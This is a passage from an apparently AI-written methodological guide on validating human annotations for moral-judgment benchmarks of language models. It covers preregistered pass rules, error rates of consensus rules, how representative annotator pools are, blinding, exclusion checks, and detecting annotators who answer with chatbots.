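| Rule for each key | A key matches if at least 11 of the 20 annotators choose it. "Unclear" answers stay in the count, and a tie is a mismatch. |
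| Pass rule | At least 180 keys match. |
| Other statistics | Krippendorff's alpha, for information only. |
| On failure | The authors publish the result, repair the benchmark and test it once more on new annotators. After a second failure they withdraw the claim. |

The entry on failure has to limit the number of attempts. A bad benchmark with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A plan can also specify what happens when judges disagree. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) had two language models mark physics answers, and a human audit decided the verdict in every round where they disagreed by more than 25%.

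The threshold must also be one that a good benchmark can reach. Zhu and Zhang set out to test whether a model can tell from partial reasoning how a solution is progressing. They first required the model's repeated rankings to correlate at 0.90, but the correlation was 0.40. They redesigned the procedure and required 99% of replayed rankings to match, but only 78% did. The research ended there, after 52,988 attempted requests. They had set both thresholds without first measuring how stable such rankings are, and concluded that no instrument of this kind could have met them. A pilot with about 2% of the requests would have revealed the problem.

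They now recommend running a pilot, simulating how often the proposed rule would pass a good and a bad instrument, and committing to the rule only if the good one passes at least 90% of the time and the bad one at most 10%. When the rule will be applied to human ratings, the pilot should use annotators whose answers will not count towards the result.

Even a careful plan may have to change. A useful label for a deviation includes what the researchers had already seen before deviating. Zhu and Zhang fixed part of their second campaign after seeing two development results, so they do not describe that campaign as fully fixed in advance. Xu and Chen (2026) were stricter in *What Does a Harness Repair?*. They registered a study of prompt optimization on the Open Science Framework but failed to commit certain digital fingerprints, which they call render hashes, before the first replication request,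 so they labelled all of the study's results descriptive. The lapse may have changed nothing, but readers cannot check, which is a good reason for the weaker label.

If the invented authors discover after the ratings are collected that a typo reversed the meaning of one dilemma, they should report the number of matches with and without that dilemma, and use the registered count to decide whether the benchmark passes.

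### A gate with five annotators

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) applied a pass rule to much simpler material than dilemmas. They tested whether the internal components that influence a language model's moral verdicts respond to morality in particular or to any judgment of conduct. For this they needed pairs of short phrases that differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground. They also needed pairs that differ in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and descriptive pairs that involve no judgment of conduct. A language model drafted the pairs. If people had seen the etiquette pairs as moral ones, comparing the two kinds would have been meaningless.

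Five annotators rated 242 pairs, each in a different random order. They did not know a pair's category, the expected results or how any model had responded, and they were instructed to work alone and without an AI assistant. For each pair, they chose the better version and said how much worse the other one was. They also said whether anyone's action, choice or work was being judged and, if so, rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference had to do with each of the five standards.

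Liga and colleagues kept a pair if it met all of these conditions:

- At least four of the five annotators chose the intended version as better.
- At least four saw the intended class of standard: moral, some other norm, or none. An annotator who gave the moral standard and another standard the same top rating counted towards neither class.
- The median moral rating was at least 2 for a moral pair and at most 1 for any other pair.
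- Every annotator answered the deciding questions, and no more than two flagged the pair as unclear.

The plan also required at least 60 moral pairs, 60 pairs about other norms and 24 descriptive pairs. For each kind of non-moral norm, enough annotators had to confirm the specific norm in at least ten pairs. Prudence had only eight such pairs after the first round, so the same annotators rated 17 spare pairs, and seven more qualified. Collecting more data after a shortfall would normally be suspicious, but the plan had already specified when to do so and how.

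Of the 242 pairs, 227 passed: 80 of the 89 moral pairs, 107 of the 113 about other norms and all 40 descriptive ones. All 15 rejected pairs failed on the class of standard, mostly because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. The paper's table of rejections accounts for only eight of the nine moral pairs that failed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.977 on which version was better and only 0.335 on how much worse the other one was. The second rating did not affect whether a pair stayed.

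Alpha for the class of standard was 0.738 with all five standards kept separate and 0.851 with the answers grouped into the three classes that the rule uses. If the pass rule had required an alpha of at least 0.80, the choice between five standards and three classes would have decided the outcome. Liga and colleagues did not use alpha as a threshold, and they disclose that they added the 0.851 figure after writing the plan.

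They also ran 14 models on all 282 candidate pairs, including those the annotators later rejected or never saw, but did not look at the results until the list of retained pairs was final. Researchers who see the models' responses earlier may keep the pairs that give a clear result and find plausible reasons to drop the others.

Before running any model on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, the retention rule, the minimum numbers, the rating form, the analysis code and how they would interpret each possible result. They mention no public registry in their account of the plan, so readers have to trust them about the order of events. They do list later changes in detail. For instance, the first rating form asked annotators to pick a single standard for each pair. Liga and colleagues replaced it before anyone had returned a workbook, and the annotators started again.

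The plan left the number of annotators open. It accepted every workbook that arrived before the list was final and defined the required majority as two thirds of the annotators, rounded up, which is four votes for either five or six annotators. If the population is evenly split on a pair, the chance of at least four votes for the intended answer is 18.75% with five annotators and 34.4% with six. Nothing suggests that Liga and colleagues exploited this, but a registration should state the number of annotators.

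All five annotators were non-native speakers of English who had used it regularly for six to ten years. They evidently understood the phrases, since their alpha for the better version was 0.977. They are less able to judge connotations. One of the aesthetic pairs, for example, requires judging whether "hacking the hedges" in front of a historic mansion suggests clumsy work to native speakers. Five people are also too few to represent a population. Even if they were a random sample and all agreed, the true level of agreement could be as low as 55% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

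The annotators' ratings also cannot show that people in general distinguish morality from etiquette the way this study does, because the instructions gave the annotators that distinction. The form defined moral differences by their effects on other people and listed etiquette as a separate standard with its own definition. This is prescriptive annotation, and it suits the purpose, since Liga and colleagues only needed pairs that fit their stated categories. A benchmark meant to represent a population's views would need many more annotators and a different question.

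### How often a consensus rule goes wrong

A rule like four out of five can pass items on which the population is divided and reject items on which almost everyone agrees. The outcome can depend heavily on who is on the panel. In Liga and colleagues' data, applying their two-thirds rule to only three of the annotators would have kept between 3 and 14 of the 15 rejected pairs, depending on which three were used.

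The error rates are easy to calculate if annotators are a random sample and answer independently. Let p be the share of the population that gives the intended answer. The chance that all five annotators give it is p⁵, and the chance that exactly four do is 5p⁴(1 − p). The probability that an item passes is the sum of the two. For an evenly split population, this is 1/32 + 5/32, or 18.75%. The table compares this rule with one that requires 16 of 20 votes, which is also 80%.

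| Share of the population giving the intended answer | Passes 4 of 5 | Passes 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.75% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 33.7% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 52.8% | 23.8% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 95.7% |

If the population were evenly split on all 200 invented items, about 37 would pass the four-of-five rule and about one would pass the 16-of-20 rule. The larger panel also rejects fewer good items. By Zhu and Zhang's standard, both rules pass enough of the items with 90% agreement, but only the 16-of-20 rule is strict enough with evenly split ones. The 16-of-20 rule requires 4,000 judgments instead of 1,000.

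A more realistic benchmark might have 150 items with 90% agreement and 50 on which people are evenly split. The four-of-five rule would keep about 138 of the first group and nine of the second, so half the population would reject the key for about one in 16 of the surviving items. The 16-of-20 rule would keep about 144 of the first group and most likely none of the second.

These figures assume that the authors chose the intended answer beforehand. If they let the same five people set the key, four votes for either answer are enough, and the pass rate for an evenly split item doubles to 37.5%. Extra conditions lower the pass rate. If a pair must pass on both direction and class, 90% of the population would give the intended answer to each question, and the answers to the two questions are independent, the pair passes only 84% of the time. Real annotators are also less independent of each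 other than these calculations assume. Five colleagues who share a background may all give the intended answer to an item that divides everyone else.

### A different rule for contested items

Liga and colleagues had good reason to reject pairs that divided their annotators, because they needed to know which version of a pair was better and by what standard. A consensus rule also works well for items meant to be obvious, such as a case of gratuitous cruelty, because disagreement about such an item usually means that something is wrong with it.

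Dana's case, by contrast, may be clear and the disagreement about it genuine. If 70% of Canadian adults think that Dana acted unacceptably, the four-of-five rule would delete the case about half the time and the 16-of-20 rule about three times out of four. Recruiting more annotators makes the problem worse, because a larger panel detects more reliably that agreement is below 80%. The benchmark is left with dilemmas on which people agree, so it no longer measures agreement on everyday dilemmas in general. Models' scores will probably also be too high, since *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models fail to reproduce the spread of human opinion on the cases that divide people.

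For a contested item, the pass rule should test whether people understood the case and whether the split in their answers is stable. It should not require any level of agreement. The invented authors could ask 100 people to judge each item and use the resulting distribution as its key. They could then ask a second group of 100, recruited some weeks later through a different channel, and keep the item if it meets three conditions:

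- At least 90 people in each group can correctly retell the facts on which the verdict depends.
- No more than ten in each group call the case unclear.
- The share answering "unacceptable" differs by no more than 15 percentage points between the groups.

If opinion is evenly split and stable, an item will meet the third condition about 97% of the time. If the second group comes from a population in which 80% rather than 50% answer "unacceptable", the item will fail about 99% of the time. With groups of 20, chance alone would often produce a gap of more than 15 points, even if both groups came from the same population.

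The authors must also decide in advance which rule applies to which item. They could put an item under the consensus rule if at least 80 of the first 100 people give the same answer, and under the rule for contested items otherwise. They would have to assign the items before the second group answers. Otherwise, they could reclassify any item that fails the consensus rule as contested. Fifty contested items would require 10,000 judgments, so authors with a small budget may have to include fewer items or make a narrower claim.

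### Preregistering for models that do not exist yet

Preregistration works for human ratings because the ratings do not exist when the researchers commit to the plan. But researchers can get a language model's answers at any time, so they could try 50 prompts, find one that makes the model look biased towards honesty, and then register a plan to use it.

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it along with precise criteria for which future models are eligible, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested the idea on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public language models were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of consecutive food diaries and said which day had fewer calories.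 The second day actually had fewer calories in about 50% of pairs, and Thomas and colleagues counted any result of 53% or more as a successful hack.

They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% in each task. They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

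In Thomas and colleagues' table, 44 of the 184 usable diary results (24%) reach 53%. A combination that had reached 53% on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time. Searching for a favourable prompt therefore gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage on the next model, which is the protocol's purpose. But about one result in four was still a false positive, because the 53% threshold is too low. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads 31% of the time. A conventional significance test would have required 59%. The protocol does not make up for a lenient threshold, just as registering the four-of-five rule would not change its error rate.

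Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about ten days for a new model. Using a newer model without registering would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still showed a false effect under at least one of the 11 combinations.

A moral benchmark can use this protocol alongside a human gate. The invented authors could first validate their answer keys with people. To test a claim that language models rate lies more harshly than broken promises, they could then register the prompts and analysis and run them on the next eligible model.

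### Objections and limits

Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for research on language technology in 2021, and Søgaard and colleagues joined the debate in 2023. Zhu and Zhang, who cite both papers, report that researchers in the field still rarely preregister their studies. Their own negative result illustrates one argument for doing so. It is informative because they fixed the thresholds in advance, whereas failure to meet a threshold chosen afterwards would have told readers very little.

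Much research on language models is exploratory, and preregistration allows for this because it doesn't forbid unplanned analyses. Liga and colleagues designed many of their tests after they knew the main results, and they label those tests exploratory. The common objection that researchers cannot plan for what they have not yet discovered has little force against a validity gate, which tests a claim that the authors have already made.

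Another objection is that researchers can cheat by registering many plans and publishing only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after an embargo. These measures will not stop a determined cheat, who could also collect the ratings first and register afterwards. Preregistration is more useful against self-deception. The researchers who dropped ten badly worded dilemmas believed they were improving the benchmark, and a registered plan would have forced them to notice that they were changing the rule.

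A more serious concern is that researchers can commit themselves to a bad rule in their plan, as Zhu and Zhang did. A pilot reduces this risk. If the threshold still proves unreachable, it is better to report the failure than to lower the threshold quietly, because readers can then judge whether it made sense.

Preregistration cannot repair a poor study design. If all 400 annotators come from one university, the ratings will reflect the views of people at that university. Registering an ambiguous question does not make it clearer. A benchmark can also pass under a registered rule even if the majority's moral view is wrong.

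Fixing the pass rule in advance also doesn't expose technical faults, and repeating the study can miss them too. Xu and Chen describe a search for better prompts and settings around a small model tuned on ageing research. The search produced an apparent improvement that held up on new data, but a later audit found that the program had been sending the model the correct answers as part of the conversation, in both the original run and the replication. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced similar faults into their own experiments, replication reproduced the distorted result in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. If the invented authors' web form displayed the answer key, their registered study would collect 4,000 contaminated judgments, and the benchmark would probably pass. Before recruiting anyone, they should have someone outside the team complete the form exactly as an annotator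 would see it.

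## Choosing annotators who represent the relevant population

The registered plan for the invented benchmark specifies 400 adults living in Canada but not how to choose them. The authors have to base that choice on their claim, because different claims need different samples.

| A model agrees with... | Whom to ask | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| most people in this country | Residents, in proportions that match the census | Some people are not online or do not speak the survey's language |
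| most users of this product | A random draw from user accounts | A draw from conversations would count heavy users many times |
| most moral philosophers | A random draw from a list, such as the staff of philosophy departments | The result depends on which countries and traditions the list covers |
| most of humanity | Samples from many countries, in local languages, weighted by population | No list of humanity exists, and large groups are out of reach |

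Authors who cannot meet the last row's requirements should make a smaller claim. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of moral judgments about images. It defines alignment as agreement with its own English-speaking annotators in the US and UK, and says that this does not mean universal moral correctness. A claim about English speakers in those countries in general would need a representative sample of them.

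### Experts and lay people

If the claim is about what most Canadian adults think, the annotators need to be ordinary Canadian adults. A panel of philosophers would be a poor substitute, even if its members were wiser, because their wisdom would not make them representative. Lay people are also the right judges of whether a case is clear to its intended readers.

Experts are more useful when the task takes training. Few untrained people could have written MoReBench's rubrics, for example. For *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) had expert native speakers label 3,000 tweets in four languages using ten categories of moral sentiment and mark the words that justified each label. An untrained person would have to learn the coding guide first. Experts in other fields can check facts, such as whether a nurse in a dilemma could have given the drug without a doctor's signature.

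Even expert annotation needs more than one judge. Trager and colleagues had two annotators for Portuguese but only one each for English, Italian and Persian. With a single annotator, nobody can tell which labels follow from the guide and which reflect that person's own reading of it.

Expert verdicts on contested cases also depend on who is on the panel. Ten philosophers who mostly judge acts by their consequences might excuse Dana's lie, and ten equally expert philosophers who mostly believe in strict duties might condemn it. For a normative claim, experts can judge whether a consideration is relevant or an argument is valid more reliably than they can judge which side is right. If the claim is about experts' verdicts, researchers need to sample experts as carefully as they would the public, which is hard in practice. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, recruited 48 lawyers and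 judges through school alumni connections, and such a group may differ from the profession in many ways.

Annotators can also act as informants, who report a community's norms instead of giving their own opinions. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used local annotators in this way to test how AI models handle law and custom in six Asia-Pacific countries. One example is giving someone a clock, which is taboo in Chinese culture because the phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. A person can know about this taboo without sharing it. Three informants may be enough for a custom that everyone knows, but on a subject such as gender roles, three from one community may describe a norm that their neighbours reject.

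### Checking a pool against its population

A representativeness check compares the people who answered with the people the claim is about. The authors should plan it before they recruit anyone and register it with the pass rule. It has six steps:

1. Name the population, including the place, the age range and the year.
2. Choose the characteristics that predict moral judgment, using earlier studies or a pilot. Age, religion, education and first language are common candidates. The authors also need to know how common each characteristic is in the population.
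3. Compare the pool's share of each group with the population's share.
4. Set a minimum number of people for each group that matters, and keep recruiting in that group until it is full.
5. Weight the answers to correct the differences that remain.
6. Report who is still missing.

Suppose that a population is half group A and half group B, but a pool of 100 annotators has 80 people from A and 20 from B. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B accept a certain act, then 56 annotators from A and 6 from B accept it, and the raw acceptance rate is 62%.

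To weight the answers, the authors divide each group's share of the population by its share of the pool. Each member of A then counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 people and each member of B as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted number who accept the act is 56 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5 = 50 out of 100. The raw figure would have made the answer key "acceptable", even though the population is evenly split.

Weighting costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on 20 people. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

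100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

In this example, the weighted pool of 100 is as precise as a balanced pool of 32 people from each group. Minimum group sizes prevent a much larger loss of precision. If the original pool had contained only two members of B, each would have counted as 25 people and the effective sample would have been about eight.

Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the annotator pool. If groups A and B each make up half the population and the pool contains nobody from B, the annotations may show that 70% of A accept an act, but the share of B who accept it could be anything from 0% to 100%. The share of the whole population who accept it could therefore be anything from 35% to 85%. Recruiting more annotators from A does not narrow this range.

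Filling such a gap with a language model's ratings would be circular in a human validity gate, because the answer key for testing models would then come partly from a model. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, had a model produce ratings in the role of people with given backgrounds, and these matched human ratings moderately well. They used the model's ratings to train a program that predicts how annotators will rate a text, which is a reasonable use.

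Weighting also assumes that the members of B in the pool resemble those outside it. Suppose the 20 who signed up are mostly young city-dwellers and only 10% of B as a whole accept the act. The correct figure is then 40%, but the weighted figure is still 50%. The authors can correct this only if they know that age and place of residence affect people's judgments and have recruited some older and rural members of B.

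### How many people each group needs

The minimum number of annotators from a group depends on what the authors want to say about that group. With 100 people from a group, the margin of error on a single question is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 20 people it is about 22 points. These figures apply only if everyone in the group judges the same item. In the invented benchmark, each person judges ten of the 200 dilemmas, so each dilemma gets far fewer judgments from the group.

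Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out in *Who and What?* that a pool can match the population over a whole dataset without matching it on any given item. Indigenous people make up about 5% of Canada's population, so a representative pool of 400 would include about 20 of them. If each annotator judges ten of the 200 dilemmas, random assignment would leave about 72 dilemmas with no Indigenous annotator. The benchmark's authors could instead assign the 20 Indigenous annotators so that they cover every dilemma once, but one person cannot represent the group's opinion of a dilemma. The authors could report how often Indigenous annotators agree with the keys overall, but would need many more of them to report agreement on each dilemma.

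### Demographic balance and the spread of values

Researchers usually balance their pools by age, gender and region because the census provides those figures. Whether the pools also represent a range of moral views depends on how well these characteristics predict moral judgment, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites several studies in which demographics explain a significant part of annotators' disagreement. It also cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, political leaning and education together explained only a limited part.

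The demographic characteristic that best predicts ratings also changes with the task. In Xu and colleagues' five datasets, race was the strongest demographic predictor of ratings for politeness and for the safety of AI conversations, although it predicted safety ratings only weakly. Age was the strongest for offensiveness, toxicity and the quality of doctors' communication with patients. Authors therefore can't assume that the characteristics that predict ratings of insults will also predict judgments about lying.

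Some of these effects may be weaker than they look. Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of harmful language, including the offensiveness ratings that Xu and colleagues used. That dataset has about 13,000 ratings from 262 people. Once Maurer and colleagues allowed for some people rating everything more harshly than others, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own. When ratings are analysed as if each came from a different person, a few harsh raters can easily make their whole age group look harsh.

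Demographics still mattered in combination with other factors. Older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones. In another dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A pool could match the population on age and on politics separately and still contain hardly any older liberals, so authors should check such combinations too.

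Values may be a better guide. For *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of online comments and filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Maurer and colleagues randomly split these people into two equal groups and analysed each separately. The only characteristic that had a clear effect by itself in both groups was how much importance people attached to care, meaning the protection of others from harm. About half of all the effects they found appeared in only one group, which is a reason not to trust any single study of this kind. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people judged which of 19 values a social media post expressed. For eight of the values, a person's own commitment to the value predicted how strongly they saw it in the posts.

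None of these studies used moral dilemmas, so the invented authors would have to run a pilot to find out what predicts verdicts on cases like Dana's. Even so, they should measure values directly if they claim that the benchmark reflects the range of moral opinion, because that is a claim about values, or if they know that their pool leans one way. The lay respondents in *Generative Gap Filling*, for example, came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research, and were more educated and more liberal than the general population.

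Balancing an annotator pool on demographics such as age and sex may do nothing to correct a skew in other traits, such as religion. Suppose half of a country's adults are religious, but only a fifth of those who join online panels are, and that these proportions hold in every age group and for both sexes. A pool drawn from those panels to match the census on age and sex will still be only 20% religious.

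The authors could measure annotators' values with a short questionnaire after the dilemmas. They can weight by the results only if a large national survey has asked the same questions. Otherwise, they can at least report how much the annotators' answers vary. They should also avoid questions that are too similar to the benchmark items. If they asked people whether lying is always wrong and then balanced the pool on the answers, they would largely determine the verdict on Dana in advance.

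### Four real pools

The Moral Machine was a public website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors were self-selected, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. A sample that large has almost no random error, but it is as biased as a small sample recruited the same way. In the earlier example, a pool of 40 million people with the same 80–20 split would still give 62%.

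D3CODE's researchers recruited people by quota instead. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports that they sought at least 450 people in each of eight world regions and at least 100 in each country. They fell short in South Korea and Qatar, and the war in Ukraine ended their efforts in Eastern Europe. The quotas make regions easy to compare, but the unweighted pool does not represent the world's population. Oceania, with under 1% of that population, supplied over 10% of the participants. Participants within a region were also often young. In Latin America, 55% were aged 18 to 30 and 13% were 50 or over. After Maurer and colleagues filtered the data, each comment had about 32 ratings on average, or about four per region. Four ratings per region are enough to compare regions across thousands of comments, but too few to show how a region's people view any single comment.

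*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) compared 25 language models with 550 people on 2,262 everyday requests for advice. In one, a manager who was afraid of layoffs wondered whether to admit that fear to the team. Ten people judged each case. People from the US or England gave about 93% of the ratings, and people under 35 gave only about 16%.

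Taubenfeld and colleagues report that nationality, age and gender made little difference to how often people chose, for example, the more empathetic action. Their figures mostly support this, although people under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and older groups 41% or 42%. But similar averages can hide opposite differences on individual items, and stability across groups within two rich English-speaking countries is weak evidence about other countries. For their main comparison, they used only cases with at least 80% agreement, partly to reduce noise from using a pool of raters as a proxy for the general population. This helps with random error, but people in one culture can agree almost unanimously on something that people elsewhere reject. They encourage others to repeat the study with more varied groups.

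Pluralis used the fewest annotators of the four, but they had the most local knowledge. Three bilingual annotators who lived in the country concerned rated each response. India, with over a billion people, had 12 annotators, four for each of three languages, and all eight who worked in Hindi or Tamil were Hindus. Singapore had 15, who worked in Malay or Tamil. None came from the Chinese community, which makes up about three quarters of the resident population, an omission that Parrish and colleagues acknowledge. Singapore's annotators were still among those who agreed with each other most, so high agreement is not evidence that the annotators represent the population.

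The recruitment firm sent a voluntary background survey to 107 contributors in Singapore and Korea, but only 34 replied, so nobody can say how representative that part of the pool was.

| Pool | How people got in | What it can support | Who is missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | They visited a website | Patterns among its visitors | Older people, women, people without college |
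| *D3CODE* | Quotas by region and country | Comparisons between regions over many items | Eastern Europeans, older people in several regions |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | A pool of available raters | Claims about US and English raters | Almost everyone else, and younger adults |
| Parrish and colleagues | Local firms and research partners | Reports of well-known local norms | Many communities within each country |

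None of these pools would suit the hypothetical Canadian benchmark. D3CODE's method comes closest, but its quotas would need to cover provinces and languages instead of world regions.

### Blinding, independence and language

Even well-chosen annotators can give misleading answers if the study influences them. Under the registered plan, annotators already don't see the key or the models' answers, and they should not know the researchers' hypothesis either. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three psychology students rated questionnaire items without knowing the hypothesis, and their forms contained no model answers. They practised on 20 items, which the researchers left out of the analysis.

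MM-SCALE's interface breaks this rule by design. A model also rates each scenario, and the interface asks annotators to confirm their judgment only if their rating differs from the model's by at least one point out of five. The model cannot overwrite anyone's rating, but annotators who have doubts when asked will probably move towards it. This may be acceptable for catching slips while building a dataset, but in a validity gate it would inflate the agreement between people and models. Pluralis had a different problem with its Korean-language prompts, because the nine people who annotated them were also co-authors of the study and knew exactly what it was for.

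Annotators should also answer before they learn what others think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, a preregistered experiment with 2,159 participants. People judged dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose users decide whether the person telling the story is at fault. Some participants then saw how the forum's users had split, without any arguments, and everyone judged the dilemma again. Of those who saw the split, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw nothing about other people's views.

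This also affects benchmarks that use the forum's own verdicts as answer keys. Commenters can read earlier comments before they write, so a thousand comments contain less information than a thousand separate judgments. Discussion between annotators has a similar effect. MFTCXplain's two Portuguese annotators discussed their disagreements after labelling, which cleared up misunderstandings and raised their agreement. Such discussion is fine if the researchers also keep and report the pre-discussion labels.

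Language limits who can take part. D3CODE's participants lived in 21 countries, but the comments they judged were in English, which excluded anyone who could not read them. The risk of excluding people this way is greater with very small pools, such as the five Central European annotators of *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. About a fifth of Canadians have French as their first language, and an English-only survey would miss those who do not read English well. Translation has to preserve the moral details of a case. Parrish and colleagues avoided machine translation because it tends to lose levels of politeness, which in Korean can affect how serious an offence seems. The invented authors could ask French-speaking annotators to retell the translated dilemmas, then check that their retellings describe the same acts as those of English speakers.

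### Exclusion checks

Most online studies exclude people who fail a test of attention or comprehension. These tests are necessary for data quality, but they can change the makeup of the pool. Suppose groups A and B each supply 50 people, and a wordy comprehension question removes 10% of A and 30% of B because more of B are reading in a second language. The pool now has 45 people from A and 35 from B, so B's share has fallen from 50% to 44%.

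Excluding people who fail attention checks can also remove minority opinions directly. Someone who answers "no" to "Is it wrong to break a promise to a friend?" may be paying attention and disagree. The checks should ask about facts, such as who asked Dana about Lee's hours. The authors should also publish how many people each check removed from each group, and weight the pool after the exclusions, not before.

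### Annotators who answer with AI tools

When annotators ask a chatbot for the answer, a moral benchmark measures a model's agreement with another model rather than with people. Chatbot answers also make opinion look more uniform than it is. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that when people were evenly divided on a case, a typical model still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time.

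The newest detailed measurements come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the US about drones in July and August 2025, and recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting. They suspected participants of using AI to write answers if they copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, pasted text for every open question, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. The second figure may be somewhat too high, since a careless person can tick "yes" to a question about AI without having used it. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

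The difference between the two websites could greatly change an answer key. Suppose that 70% of people call Dana's answer unacceptable and that every chatbot does. If 8% of annotators use a chatbot, the measured share will be about 72%. If 83.7% do, it will be about 95%, making a divided case look settled.

Xu and Malkin found several signs of AI use. When they asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, but only one of the other 153 did. Suspected AI users mostly described the shape of a red ball as "sphere" or "spherical", while the others mostly wrote "round" or "circle". Suspected AI users also took longer over the survey, so excluding very fast participants would not have caught them.

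An ordinary comprehension question identified suspected AI users only moderately well. Of the suspected users, 67.4% answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of other participants. Excluding everyone who failed would have removed about 15 suspected users and 14 other participants, and kept 31 suspected users.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI appeared to do so, compared with four of 50 in the ordinary version. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 12% of the time. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting but still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless or off-topic answers.

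These methods mostly detect pasted text, but a moral benchmark often asks only for a click on "acceptable" or "unacceptable". An annotator can read a chatbot's verdict in another window and leave almost no trace. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether the participants they suspected of using AI had answered the multiple-choice questions with it or by clicking at random. The authors in the invented example could ask for a written reason on two of each person's ten dilemmas. This would identify some people who use AI tools, but not everyone who uses them only for the verdicts.

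The figures are also more than a year old and predate the wide availability of AI agents that can complete a whole survey in a web browser. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a recent study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. This is reassuring about agents for now, but the check shows only that a person is present, and that person may still be using a chatbot. In the same paper, a detection program classified all 456 participant comments as fully human. Xu and Malkin review research in which such programs have often been unreliable, and short survey answers are especially difficult for them.

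Strict exclusion risks removing legitimate annotators. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Of these 44, 63.6% had relied on a writing style that seemed typical of AI, 43.2% had relied on answers being too fluent or generic, and 38.6% had rejected submissions. Such criteria could easily exclude a person who writes formally or who has used a translation tool to express their own view.

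The authors in the invented example would do better to choose the recruitment website carefully, ask people not to use AI, record when they paste text, with their consent, and promise to pay them whatever they admit to. They should register the rule for suspected AI use along with their other exclusion rules, and report how many keys match with and without the people it flags.

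## Measuring and reporting disagreement

The 400 annotators give 20 judgments on each of the 200 invented dilemmas. The registered plan reduces these to whether at least 11 people chose the answer in the key. That is enough for a claim about majorities, but it treats an 11–9 split the same as a unanimous verdict. It also discards the dissenters' reasons and any information about who they were, so readers can't tell whether the nine dissenters in an 11–9 split have nothing in common or all belong to one religion.

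A majority label also hides why people disagreed. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the material (such as an ambiguous text), the task (unclear instructions or a tiring form) and the annotators. They cite research in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time, so even people with identical views would sometimes disagree.

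Much disagreement between annotators is not random. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used about 35,000 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral themes such as care and loyalty. It compared a program trained to predict the labels from the text alone with one that was also given the annotator's identity. Adding the identity raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, from 62.6 to 72.8. It would not have helped if the annotators had differed only through random slips. But the differences need not be moral. A simpler program that learned only how readily each annotator used each label gained 4.2 of those 10.2 points, and some people may apply a coding scheme more liberally than others.

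### Percentage agreement, alpha and the label distribution

Percentage agreement is the share of annotator pairs that give the same answer. Of the ten people who judged Dana's case, seven answered "unacceptable" and three "acceptable". They form 45 pairs, of which 21 agree on "unacceptable" and 3 on "acceptable", so agreement is 24/45, or 53%. Averaging over the items gives a figure for the whole benchmark.

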